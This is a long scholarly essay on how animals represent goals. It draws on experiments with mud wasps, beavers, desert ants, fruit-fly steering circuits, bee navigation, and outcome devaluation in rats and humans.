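A female *Paralastor* wasp digs a hole about 8 cm deep and builds a mud funnel over the entrance. She builds a stem about 3 cm high, curves it over, and adds a bell that opens downwards. The inside is smooth, so parasitic wasps that try to get in fall out. W. H. Thorpe, an ethologist, had suggested that wasps build by comparing the nest with an inherited image of a finished one. Nicholas and Elsie Collias, who studied weaver birds, thought that each completed piece of work triggers the next. Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*,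 tested these ideas by altering funnels while their builders were away collecting mud.

When Smith broke twelve nearly finished funnels back to earlier stages, all twelve wasps rebuilt them, one of them seven times without slowing down. He also placed nearly finished funnels on the nests of four wasps that had barely begun. Three completed the new funnels, and the fourth destroyed hers and sealed the nest, probably because Smith had half blocked the entrance. Both theories can explain these results, because a wasp with an image of a finished funnel would carry on from whatever she found, and so would a wasp that responded to each stage separately.

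Smith then buried the stems. He let four wasps build to about 20 mm, added 15 mm of soil, let them build another 20 mm and added 15 mm more. They kept going until their funnels were within 4 mm of their original heights. A wasp whose funnel was normally 30 mm high would have built about 60 mm of stem, half of it underground. She therefore could not have been counting pellets of mud or aiming for a fixed length of stem. The wasps also differed from one another in a consistent way. Smith broke off four funnels twice each and measured what the wasps rebuilt:

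| Original height | First rebuilding | Second rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 26 mm | 23 mm |
| 30 mm | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| 32 mm | 36 mm | 32 mm |
| 44 mm | 42 mm | 43 mm |

This looks like a comparator with a different reference height for each wasp. But if a wasp measures the stem against her own body, she might build a taller one simply because she is bigger, without storing a height. The curve works in a similar way. When Smith tilted three funnels back so that their openings were vertical, the wasps extended the curve until the opening was again about 20 degrees from horizontal, then began the bell.

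None of this requires an image of the whole funnel, and one experiment is strong evidence against one. Smith buried four more stems, this time after the wasps had begun the curve. They continued without hesitation, building as if the ground were still at its old level, so the bell ran into the soil before they could finish it. The height that had controlled their building a short time earlier no longer had any effect. A wasp checking the funnel against a representation of a usable entrance would have had reason to stop or start again.

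Smith put more weight on an experiment in which he made holes in the necks of funnels. When a funnel was nearly complete, the wasp could not hold on to the rim and reach the hole for long enough to mend it. After delays ranging from about ten minutes to twenty hours, all four wasps in this position built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. Smith proposed that a hole in a funnel resembles the hole in the ground where building normally starts, so putting mud around it restarts the whole building sequence. He argued that an inherited image could not explain the result. An image of a normal funnel could not, but the second funnel may also have been a reasonable solution, because the wasp could not close the hole and a smooth funnel over it might still have kept parasites out.

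Successful repairs fit the idea of a represented goal better. Four wasps with less complete funnels mended similar holes from the inside, gripping the outer rim with their hind legs. A fifth had an almost finished funnel, but its bell was unusually narrow, so she could brace her legs against the sides and fill the hole. All five produced an unbroken wall, though at least one had to work from a different position. Earlier researchers had found that wasps of the same species sometimes repaired damage by different methods. Smith thought that particular kinds of damage might trigger a separate repair routine, and his experiments do not rule this out. The experiments were also small, with three to five wasps in most groups, all from one population beside a farm dam. The evidence fits a wasp with several simple comparators, each active for part of the job, perhaps including one for gaps in the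 wall.

### Beavers and the sound of running water

In the 1960s the biologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents. Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver* reports that they built dams with their parents' techniques when he released them into running water. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that they built nothing in still water until he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker. They then built over the speaker, even when it stood on dry concrete. He also let water escape from a dam visibly but silently through a clear pipe, while the speaker played the sound of a leak. According to popular accounts, the beavers still built at the speaker.

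A beaver that represented a pond with no leaks as its goal might build over a speaker in a pond, because it could reasonably take the sound as evidence of a leak. Building on dry concrete is harder to explain this way, because there was no water to hold back. The silent pipe is an even better test, because the leak and the sound were in different places. But a beaver that wanted to stop leaks could still fail to recognise a silent one.

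Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, studied one young beaver that did not respond systematically to changes in water level but went to great lengths to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided the sound. Beavers may therefore have something like a comparator with quiet as its reference. If so, the goal they represent is silence, and the pond is a useful effect of pursuing it that would explain why evolution preserved the mechanism.

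The sound could also just trigger building. Żurowski reports the view that water flooding a nest prompts a beaver to build a lodge, that this makes it readier to build a dam, and that the sound of flow strengthens the impulse. A lattice hierarchy like Gallistel's could produce this behavior. Knowing when a beaver stops would help distinguish the two explanations. If it piles mud on the speaker until the sound is muffled and then leaves, it is probably comparing what it hears with a reference.

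### Which goal does an animal have?

Even if a mouse represents a goal, it may be unclear whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use such cases to criticise attempts to measure goal-directedness, mainly in artificial agents. One measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, depends on how well an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal as well as possible. But if a maze contains no cheese, no path through it is better than any other, so a mouse's determined search for cheese scores the same as wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective and that a score shows only how well a particular model fits the system.

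This is close to Dennett's view that having a goal means being usefully predictable to someone who attributes the goal. The difficulty for an interpreter is real, but the empty maze is a strange example to support that view with. It works as an objection to the measure because the mouse might really be looking for cheese, which would be a fact about the mouse that the measure misses. Abel and Ho give another example of a difference that behaviour may hide. Someone who wants to eat out less and someone who wants to cook at home more may end up having the same meals, but the second person's goal is easier to plan from because they can start by thinking of a dish.

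Interfering with an animal can also rule out some descriptions of its goal. "30 mm of stem" and "30 mm above the ground" described a wasp's reference equally well until Smith added soil, after which only the second did. Some questions about an animal's goal may have no answer. If a mouse would always behave the same whether it was after this piece of cheese or another just like it, there may be no fact about which one its goal represents.

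### Is a goal already a thought about the future?

An animal usually pursues a goal that has not yet come about. This might seem to imply that an animal that represents a goal state already represents the future, and so cannot be bound to the present. The lecture notes on *Varieties of Meaning* encourage this inference by associating the directive side of a representation with future information.

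But the order "Door shut!" specifies a condition of the door without specifying a time. Someone going through a checklist could use the same two words to report that the door is already shut. They are an order when someone uses them to make the door match them. The order contains nothing about the future. If it works, the door shuts afterwards only because causes come before their effects. Likewise, neither the reference nor the perceived value in a comparator has a date. The error takes time to shrink, but the comparator does not have to represent that time.

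A goal can be something that is already the case. When the room reaches 20 °C, the thermostat's setting doesn't change, and the thermostat keeps the room at that temperature. It is simpler to say that the setting represents 20 °C throughout, whether or not the room is at that temperature, than to say that it represents a future 20 °C, because then what it represents would have to change once the room got there. Likewise, a mouse that is already hiding from a cat can have the goal of being under cover.

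Representing something that lies in the future is different from representing it as future. An unfulfilled goal concerns the future in the sense that whatever would fulfil it has yet to happen. A photograph of a child taken in 1950 concerns the past in the same sense, although it may have no date on it.

The mouse has to keep its goal of being at the oats separate from what it perceives, or it would start chewing before it reached them. It can do this without marking the goal as "not yet", by using the two differently, just as a comparator has one input for the reference and another for the perceived value. A "not yet" mark would add something only if the mouse could use it, for instance to treat a goal for now differently from a goal for tomorrow.

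The comparison with "Door shut!" does not work for every goal. Nobody can deliberately carry out the order "Door shut by nine" without some way of representing nine o'clock. Similarly, if an animal aims to be home before dark, its goal includes a time. A present-bound animal cannot have such a goal, although fading light could trigger its undated goal of being at home. The two animals might behave identically on most evenings.

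So a goal-state representation can lack tense and date, but this does not prove that any particular animal's does. How animals represent time is a separate dispute, and the answer depends partly on what else they do with their goals. People also use their intentions as information about the future. But if the mouse's representation of being at the oats does nothing except guide the mouse until its perception matches, there is no reason to think the mouse also represents being there later.

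## Steering towards a remembered place

A mouse that represents being at the oats still has to find out which way to run. When it can smell them, it only has to follow the smell. Heading straight for something one perceives is called beaconing, and *Animal navigation without mental representation* points out that people do it too, for example when they walk to a tree by keeping their eyes on it. But if the oats are three rooms away, the mouse has to remember where they are, and it can't use that memory unless it also knows its own location.

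For the same reason, Millikan's honeybee cannot use its map until it recognises a landmark. Marking the hive as its goal, or adding a mark for the bee itself, would not change this. The map on an airliner's cabin screen shows a little plane, but something outside the map has to keep that plane in the right place. Likewise, the bee would have to perceive where it is to keep its own mark in the right place. Without such a mark, it would have to find the place it perceives on the map.

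Suppose the bee sees an oak just to its north, and its map shows the hive 200 metres east of the oak. By combining the two, the bee can fly east and slightly north to the hive. This direction is right only if the oak it sees is the one on its map. If the bee has mistaken another tree for that oak, it will fly the wrong way, even if it sees the tree's position correctly and its map is accurate. Millikan credits the bee with this simple inference, but the conclusion does not have to be a further thought, because the two representations can guide the bee's wings directly.

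Millikan adds that a bee's map need not have a time dimension. She also expects an animal with a map to spend some effort making it, by exploring without a particular errand. Young honeybees do make orientation flights before they start to forage.

### Path integration in desert ants

Some animals can keep track of where they are without recognising anything. The ant *Cataglyphis fortis* looks for dead insects on North African salt pans, where there are almost no landmarks. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, it makes trips of up to 1,200 metres and returns in a straight line. It does this by path integration, adding up the directions and distances of its movements to keep a constant record of which way the nest is and how far. This record is called the home vector.

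Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its distance from the nest is

√(30² + 40²) = 50 metres.

To get home it has to cover 30 metres to the west and 40 metres to the south. Measured clockwise from north, that is a bearing of

180° + arctan(30/40) ≈ 217°.

An ant that wandered about and ended up at the same point would have the same home vector, because only the totals matter.

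If an experimenter picks up the ant at this point and carries it 20 metres east, its home vector does not change, because the ant takes no steps while being carried. It still runs 50 metres at 217 degrees and ends up 20 metres east of the nest.

Real ants make this mistake even when there is plenty of evidence of where they are. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Knaden and Wehner, who carried ants from a feeding site directly to the nest entrance. The ants could smell the nest, and their nestmates were running in and out of the hole. The carried ants still hurried away from the nest, in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeding site. The home vector returns to zero only when the ant is inside the nest, whether it went in by itself or the experimenter made it go in.

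The home vector is therefore a representation, partway between egocentric and objective. It does not change when the ant turns on the spot, because it uses compass directions, but it changes when the ant walks, because one end is at the ant's current position.

The home vector is weaker evidence that the ant represents a goal state. Going home always means reducing the vector to zero, so the ant could follow a fixed rule and never need a separate representation of being at the nest. A stored food vector is better evidence. Voegeli and colleagues report that an ant can remember for several days where it found food and use the memory to return, even if familiar landmarks point another way. Such a vector can have any direction and length, and the ant can use it to determine when it has gone far enough.

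To keep its vector up to date, an ant needs a compass and a way of measuring distance. It gets directions mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Researchers long puzzled over how it measures distance. Ants carrying heavy food do not misjudge the way home, so they are not measuring distance by effort. According to *Walking on inclines*, Wittlinger and colleagues showed that ants use some kind of step counter.

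In that experiment, published in 2006, ants walked ten metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. The researchers then lengthened some ants' steps by gluing stilts made of pig bristles to their legs, and shortened other ants' steps by cutting their legs short. They put the ants in a parallel channel and let them walk home. The ants on stilts went about 15 metres before they began searching for the nest, the ants on stumps went less than 6, and unaltered ants went about 10. These distances are roughly what one would expect if each ant took as many steps back as it had taken on the way out. When the altered ants later made the whole trip on their altered legs, both groups stopped at about the right distance.

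### A shortcut between two feeders

An ant that remembers two feeding places could in principle work out how to get from one to the other. Voegeli and colleagues tested this with channels that let ants see a strip of sky but none of the surrounding landscape. One channel led 4.5 metres from the nest to feeder A, and another, at 45 degrees to the first, led 5.7 metres to feeder B. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B and two more to A. Then the researchers removed the feeders and opened a new channel that ran left and right from the end of A's channel. B's old position was 4.1 metres along it, on one side.

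Of 60 trained ants, 40 were on B's side when they first turned round. Of 17 ants that had only ever visited A, eight first turned round on the left and nine on the right. A third of the trained ants started the wrong way, but as they kept searching, they spread out more and more towards B.

The ants' mistakes are even better evidence. Seeing only a strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, and earlier research had measured the distortion. At some hours an ant should have judged B to be nearer than it was, and at others farther away. The ants concentrated their searches closer to these mistaken positions than to the real one, which they would not have done if they had been following a smell from B.

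The calculation is a subtraction. Take the first channel as running north, with B's channel to its right. A is then 4.5 metres north of the nest, while B is 4.03 metres east and 4.03 metres north. To get from A to B, the ant has to go

(4.03, 4.03) − (0, 4.5) = (4.03, −0.47),

or almost due east for about 4.1 metres. This has the form of Millikan's inference, with the nest in the place of the oak. The ant's path integration tells it where it is relative to the nest, its memory tells it where B is relative to the nest, and together they give a direction. It does not have to imagine walking there.

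Ants are less flexible in other ways. In an experiment by Wehner and colleagues, ants repeatedly found food in one place and had to start for home from another. Even after dozens of trips, they did not learn to go straight home from the second place. They adjusted their home vector by some angle, but their outward vector changed with it and always remained its exact reverse, as if the ants had a single memory that they could use in either direction.

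### A goal direction in the fly brain

Experiments on ants show what an ant must have stored, but not where or how. In fruit flies, researchers have found cells that appear to represent a goal direction, and they can change the goal by stimulating those cells. The main evidence comes from two studies published together, *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024). In both, researchers held a fly in place on a floating ball so it could walk without going anywhere. As the fly turned, a bright bar moved round it on a screen, as the sun would. Flies in this situation often choose a direction and walk in it for hundreds of body lengths.

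A group of cells called EPG acts as the fly's compass. At any moment, only some of them are very active, and the position of this bump of activity shows which way the fly is facing. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a similar bump in another group of cells, FC2. While a fly walks straight towards its goal, both bumps stay still, so the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. To the fly, this was as if something had spun it round. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees and the FC2 bump stayed where it was. Afterwards, the fly turned back to its old direction. (The researchers used only trials in which it did, because otherwise it might simply have changed its goal. This left 14 trials for EPG and 17 for FC2.)

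The researchers then used a laser to create an FC2 bump at one of two places, which should represent directions about half a circle apart. The flies turned and held a steady course, and their courses for the two places differed by 166 degrees on average. With the bump at the same place, different flies headed in different directions relative to the bar. This was expected because each fly's compass has its own setting, just as two people could draw the same map with different sides at the top. The experiment also shows that the same bump can produce a left or right turn, depending on which way the fly is facing, so the bump is not a command to turn in one particular direction.

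The heading and the goal come together in 24 cells called PFL3, some of which send their signals to the left side of the brain and some to the right. The right-hand cells are most active when the fly is facing to the left of its goal, and they make it turn right. The left-hand cells do the opposite. Let H be the direction the fly is facing and G its goal, both measured clockwise, and let φ be the angle from the goal at which each side is most active, about 70 degrees. The total activity on the two sides is then roughly

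right = a + b cos(H − G + φ)

left = a + b cos(H − G − φ),

where a and b are constants. Subtracting the left from the right gives

right − left = 2b sin φ × sin(G − H).

The fly turns right when this difference is positive and left when it is negative. If its goal is 30 degrees to the right, it turns right at half the maximum strength, since sin 30° = 0.5. If it is facing its goal, the difference is zero and the fly goes straight.

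The comparison works only because a PFL3 cell's firing rises more steeply as its input grows, so the cell responds especially strongly when the heading and the goal both match its preferred directions. If each cell simply added its two inputs, the total on each side would be the same whichever way the fly faced, because the cells' preferred directions are spread evenly round the circle. Squaring the sum of the inputs is a simple approximation of the steepening response, and it produces exactly the two totals above.

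When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated PFL3 cells on one side, flies usually turned to that side. They also blew air at flies from a fixed direction, which the flies turned to face, then switched the air off and rotated the flies 180 degrees in virtual reality. Ordinary flies went back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced EPG cells could still face the wind while it blew, but could not find its direction again afterwards. A fly can face a wind it feels using only an egocentric response, such as turning left if the wind is on the left, but it needs a compass to return to a remembered direction. Silencing about ten of the 24 PFL3 cells had a small effect, about the size their model predicted.

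The formula has a flaw that engineers know from machines that steer the same way. When the fly faces directly away from its goal, sin 180° = 0, so it should hardly turn. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly in this position. They traced this to another group of cells, PFL2, which are most active when the fly faces the wrong way. Stimulating these cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and walk more slowly or backwards. In the researchers' model, PFL2 cells amplify small differences between left and right. Flies can therefore make large corrections fast and small ones gently, without swinging past the goal. Their steering follows the sine curve only roughly.

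*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) shows the same system at work when the fly's goal keeps changing. Flies walked in the dark along a virtual corridor that smelled of cider vinegar. They followed one edge of it, repeatedly walking out into clean air and coming back. Outside, they could still get a compass bearing from the wind, but they could not sense where the smell was. Several seconds before a fly turned back, its FC2 bump began to point towards the edge, and silencing the FC2 cells made flies worse at returning. When the researchers removed the smell while a fly was outside, the fly walked in the direction that had brought it back before and continued for hundreds of millimetres beyond where it had last met the smell, which suggests that it remembered the direction but not the distance.

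The fly has the parts of a comparator, with FC2 as the reference and EPG as the perceived value, both expressed as compass directions. When researchers changed the reference without changing what the fly perceived, the fly steered accordingly. No experiment on a wasp or a beaver provides comparable evidence. The FC2 bump moves before the fly turns, but it represents only the direction to take, and a plan would also have to represent what will happen on the way.

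However, a direction is a very minimal goal, since a fly that keeps walking north-west may not represent anything as being there. Mussells Pires and colleagues think the same circuit may help insects steer towards particular places, but they did not test this. They also saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's goal seemed to stay the same, so the goal may be stored elsewhere. When Siliciano's flies were inside the smell, the FC2 bump followed the direction they were facing, so its role as a goal depends on what the fly is doing.

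### Do bees have maps?

Millikan based her claim that bees have maps partly on James Gould's work. In 1986 Gould reported that he had trained honeybees to visit a feeding site, caught them as they left the hive, and carried them to another place from which they could not see the site. They flew straight towards the site. Since they had not flown that route before, he concluded that they had a map. Others soon offered a simpler explanation. Fred Dyer found in 1991 that bees took such shortcuts when they could see landmarks they knew from their usual route, but failed when he released them in a quarry, where they could not see those landmarks.

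Radar later let researchers follow single bees across open country. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught bees leaving a feeding site and released them elsewhere. At first the bees behaved like displaced ants and flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder. After searching for a while, they flew several hundred metres straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then to the hive, although they could see neither when they set off. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, explains such flights by a network of remembered places, each tied to compass directions. *Navigation outside of the box* takes the radar results to have shown that bees behave as if they had a map.

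These flights show that a bee knows more than the vector from its latest trip, but it is less clear that it needs a map. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) modelled insect memory on a computer using path integration and separate landmark memories, with no overall map. In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues disturbed bees' internal clocks, which made their sun compass wrong. The bees set off in the wrong direction but still got home. The researchers took this as proof of a map, but critics replied that the bees could have used familiar views of the skyline.

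Shortcuts have also lost much of their value as evidence for maps. For decades, many researchers treated a new shortcut as a sign that an animal had a map, but Voegeli's ants took one using path integration alone. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. The paper still describes the existence of maps in insects as highly contentious.

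Researchers disagree partly about what to call a map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most require at least that an animal represent several places in one coordinate system and be able to find routes between any of them. By that standard, an ant that knows the positions of two feeders relative to the nest has something close to a very small map, although Voegeli and colleagues present their result as support for the opposing view. But there is also a factual question about whether a bee combines everything it knows about an area or stores a separate direction for each place it recognises.

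Millikan's own argument helps explain why this question is hard to settle. A bee must recognise something to use a map, but whatever it recognises might instead remind it of a direction it stored there earlier. If the bee is released where it recognises nothing, neither a map nor a stored direction would help it. Researchers would have to find a place from which a map gives the right course but no stored direction or familiar view does. They would also need to know what the bee has seen on earlier flights, which is hard to be sure of.

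Her main point holds whether or not bees have maps. If a bee has no map but remembers that the hive is south of a certain oak, it still has to recognise the oak before the memory can guide it. The lack of a map would, however, cast doubt on her further suggestion that bees are born with something like a blank map, which already has the geometry of space and only needs filling in.

### Why causes are harder than places

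An ant reaches its nest by representing the situation it wants and the situation it is in, and acting on the difference. Millikan argues that this method does not work for goals that an animal can reach only by making things happen. Her example is an animal that wants to be sheltered in a certain sort of house. It may represent the house in detail and know a great deal about what leads to what, but none of this gives it a direction to start in.

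Steering to a place is easier because the geometry of space is fixed. Any two points on open ground are separated by a definite direction and distance, even if nobody has ever gone from one to the other. An ant that goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north ends up where it would have if it had gone north first, so it can add up its steps and forget their order. With causes, the order matters, since pushing a locked door opens it only if it has been unlocked first. Each thing an animal does also changes what it can do next, so the possible futures keep branching, and there is no equivalent of a straight line from the present to the goal. Millikan concludes that an animal cannot use dead reckoning here, meaning that it cannot calculate a course from its position alone. It would have to try out different chains of events in its head until one of them led to the goal.

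The contrast between spatial and causal problems is less sharp than this suggests. A mouse whose home vector points through a wall needs to know where the gap is, and some causal problems have something like a direction. A person who is too cold can turn the heating up a little, see whether that helps, and turn it up again, because each step brings the room closer to the right temperature. Steering of this kind works when reducing the difference between the present situation and the goal is a good guide to the next step. It usually works for an ant on a salt pan, and often for a mouse in a house, which can follow the wall when it cannot go straight.

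Steering towards a remembered place fails for the woman who wants food from her locked kitchen. She knows where the kitchen is, and path integration could take her to the door in the dark. But the key is in her coat, and if the coat is at the other end of the house, she has to move away from the food first to get the key.

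## Choosing by what an outcome is worth now

A rat in a laboratory box presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. Pressing does not bring the rat closer to the food, and the rat may even have to leave the tray to reach the lever, just as the woman who wants food from her locked kitchen has to walk away from it to get the key. But the rat does not have to work out what it needs, because it has pressed the lever many times and food has followed.

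A rat may press a lever because it has learned that pressing produces pellets and it wants pellets. Or it may press out of habit, which is a learned readiness to do something in certain surroundings, whatever the action leads to now. As long as the rat is hungry and likes the pellets, it will press either way.

### Making the food unattractive

Psychologists separate these explanations with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by giving it lithium chloride after a meal of them, which makes it feel sick. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces anything. If it presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, it has combined two things it learned separately, that pressing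 brings the pellets and that they are now unattractive.

The last stage has to take place without food. If pellets still came, the rat could press out of habit, taste one, find it unpleasant, and press a little less each time. It would then be learning something new about pressing, and the experiment would not show what it knew beforehand.

A rat that has recently been sick might also press less because it has lost interest in food generally. To control for this, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one for pressing a lever and the other free. The foods came on separate days in one experiment and strictly alternated within each session in another. Some rats were then given an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the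 food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

This is hard to explain if rewards only strengthen the connection between seeing a lever and pressing it. Both groups had earned their rewards in the same way, so that connection should have been equally strong in both. The rats must have learned something about which food pressing produced. They passed the devaluation test, which Abel and Ho take to show whether an animal's goals combine with new knowledge.

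Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on how much practice the rats had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after acquiring an aversion to the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 did not. The usual explanation is that two systems control what a rat does. One uses knowledge of outcomes, and the other gradually takes over as repetition strengthens a direct connection between the surroundings and the action. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair either system while sparing the other.

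A habit is less flexible but may still be useful. Seed, Clayton and colleagues suggest in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making* that repeating what has worked is safe in a stable environment, because the animal relies on evidence instead of risking a mistake in evaluating its options. It is also simpler and may be faster.

Sensitivity to devaluation depends on the reward schedule and the available choices as well as on practice. Rats become insensitive more easily when food becomes available at intervals, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when they get it for a certain number of presses. Rats that can choose between two actions with different outcomes may stay sensitive even after long training. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were insensitive after extensive training, as expected,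 but also at the very start, when they had hardly had time to form a habit. At that stage they also readily pressed unfamiliar levers.

An action can depend on both a signal and the current value of its outcome. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats used a signal to select a response, but they made that response less after its outcome lost value. The paper suggests that the signal indicated which response would now produce the food, rather than triggering a particular movement. A present-bound animal needs to use signals this way if it is to choose by perception without acting out of habit.

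### Looking for habits in people

In people, the effect of long practice has been surprisingly difficult to reproduce. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show it. People who had pressed keys for snacks over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had done so for one. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then tried five times to produce habits by giving people more training:

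| Participants | What they did | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressed a pedal to prevent a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Pressed a pedal to prevent a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Pressed a key to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | Pressed a key for sweets or corn chips | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
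| 51 | Pressed a key for sweets or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, a square on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless the participant pressed the left pedal. A square on the right meant the same for the right wrist and pedal. After training, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant that this wrist was now safe. People then pressed the pedal for that wrist 74 percent less, but the other pedal only 2 percent less. Longer training did not reliably shrink the difference.

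The other experiments gave similar results. In the coin experiment, people learned some signals over three days and others in a single day, and then a pretend stock market crash made certain coins worthless. They held back equally well for both sets of signals. The last two experiments closely repeated Tricomi's procedure, with participants eating one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it, and longer training again made no difference. Four laboratories later ran a joint experiment and found no overall effect of the amount of training.

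People may form habits in these experiments and then override them. They know they are being tested, and they have been told which signal is safe. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to pay attention to the task. The training may also have been too short. One diary study found that new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254.

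Habits are also hard to measure with this test. Someone who keeps pressing for worthless coins may have a strong habit, or may only be bad at using what they know about the coins. Some people in de Wit's experiments kept responding for devalued outcomes, but more practice did not make them do it more. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that in some earlier studies, other tests showed that people knew things about the outcomes that could have controlled their seemingly habitual behaviour. So passing a devaluation test is fairly good evidence that an animal uses a representation of the outcome, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it has none.

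### Belief and desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is intentional only if it follows rationally from a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. Both conditions can be tested in a rat that presses a lever for food. If the rat presses because it believes that pressing produces food, it should change its behavior when pressing stops producing food. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less when the food loses its value.

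The tests can give different results. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats received the drug MK-801 when they recalled a well-practised response. Afterwards they still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed less sensitive to whether their action produced the food. Untreated rats were sensitive to both, so a devaluation test alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

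One severe test of an animal's belief that an action produces an outcome is to make the action prevent that outcome. Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away when they ran towards it and came closer when they ran away. They kept running towards it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that this might not be irrational, because the chicks still reached the bowl about 30 percent of the time, which could have been enough for them to keep believing that approaching works.

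Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with records of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Pecking died away because the signal no longer came before food. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking returned. This happened twice in 40 trials. A bird that believed pecking produced food should have become less sure of this when it got food without pecking, but getting that food made this pigeon start pecking again.

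Seed and colleagues point out that animals with maps are harder to classify. A honeybee flying home by map looks goal-directed, but it probably does not represent its flying as the cause of its arrival. Dickinson therefore suggested that sensitivity to both causes and value should be enough to show that an action is goal-directed, but that an animal might qualify without sensitivity to causes if there were other evidence. Heyes and Dickinson had been stricter in 1995. They doubted that anyone could know whether a bee's map represented anything to the bee unless the map guided behaviour that made sense given its content.

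Steering can supply the kind of evidence that the stricter view requires. Voegeli's ants searched near where their distorted compass put the second feeder, so their behaviour made sense given a mistaken representation, and they did not need a belief about causes. The belief and desire tests are better suited to lever presses and other actions whose results do not depend on where the animal is going.

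### The associative reply

Even a rat that passes both tests might not have a belief and a desire in any demanding sense. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill describes a standard distinction between responses, which associations can explain, and purposive actions, which need an explanation in terms of the agent's reasons. On the associative view, a rat's associations may be rich enough to make it look as if the rat is acting for reasons.

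Some of what rats do, but not all of it, has a simple explanation: the lever has become a signal for food, and rats approach signals for food they like. If the food becomes unpleasant, the lever loses its attraction and the rat presses less. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a hanging pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole was the same in both cases, so its attraction cannot explain why they pushed less in one direction than the other.

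Another possibility is that thinking of an outcome triggers the action that used to produce it. This would explain why a picture of popcorn makes people more likely to press the key that earned popcorn. But *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* reports that this effect does not change immediately when the outcome loses its value, so an association between the thought of a pellet and pressing is not enough to pass a devaluation test.

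Dickinson's more elaborate proposal, the associative-cybernetic model, adds the missing step without requiring a sentence-like belief. Seeing the lever makes a rat slightly ready to press it, and that readiness activates its memory of the pellets that have followed pressing. The memory makes the rat readier to press if it currently likes the pellets and less ready if it dislikes them.

Seed and colleagues classify this as a kind of simulation, and it may already be one step of look-ahead. The rat considers a result before it acts if the activated memory represents what pressing would bring now, but not if the memory only makes it more or less ready to press. Both processes could be called associative and would produce the same behaviour, so neither the label nor the behaviour settles whether the rat is present-bound.

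Seed and colleagues also suggest that both accounts may be right, with the belief-desire account describing what the rat computes and the associative account describing how. They add that existing associative models may not explain everything. In a 2006 experiment by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues, rats learned that a light came before a tone and also before food. When they heard the tone, they looked for food, as if the light had been on. When they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they looked for food less. This difference would make sense if the rats treated the light as the cause of the tone, because a tone they had produced themselves would not be evidence that the light had been on.

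### Having to taste the food first

In the 1980s, Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without either reward. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that thirst affected the rats' choice only if they had already had a chance to drink the solution while thirsty, in which case they favoured the action that had earned it.

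Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats trained to press while hungry did not press noticeably less when they were no longer hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. After longer training, they needed more of this experience before it affected their pressing. Likewise, rats trained when full do not press more when hungry until they have found out how good the pellets are in that state.

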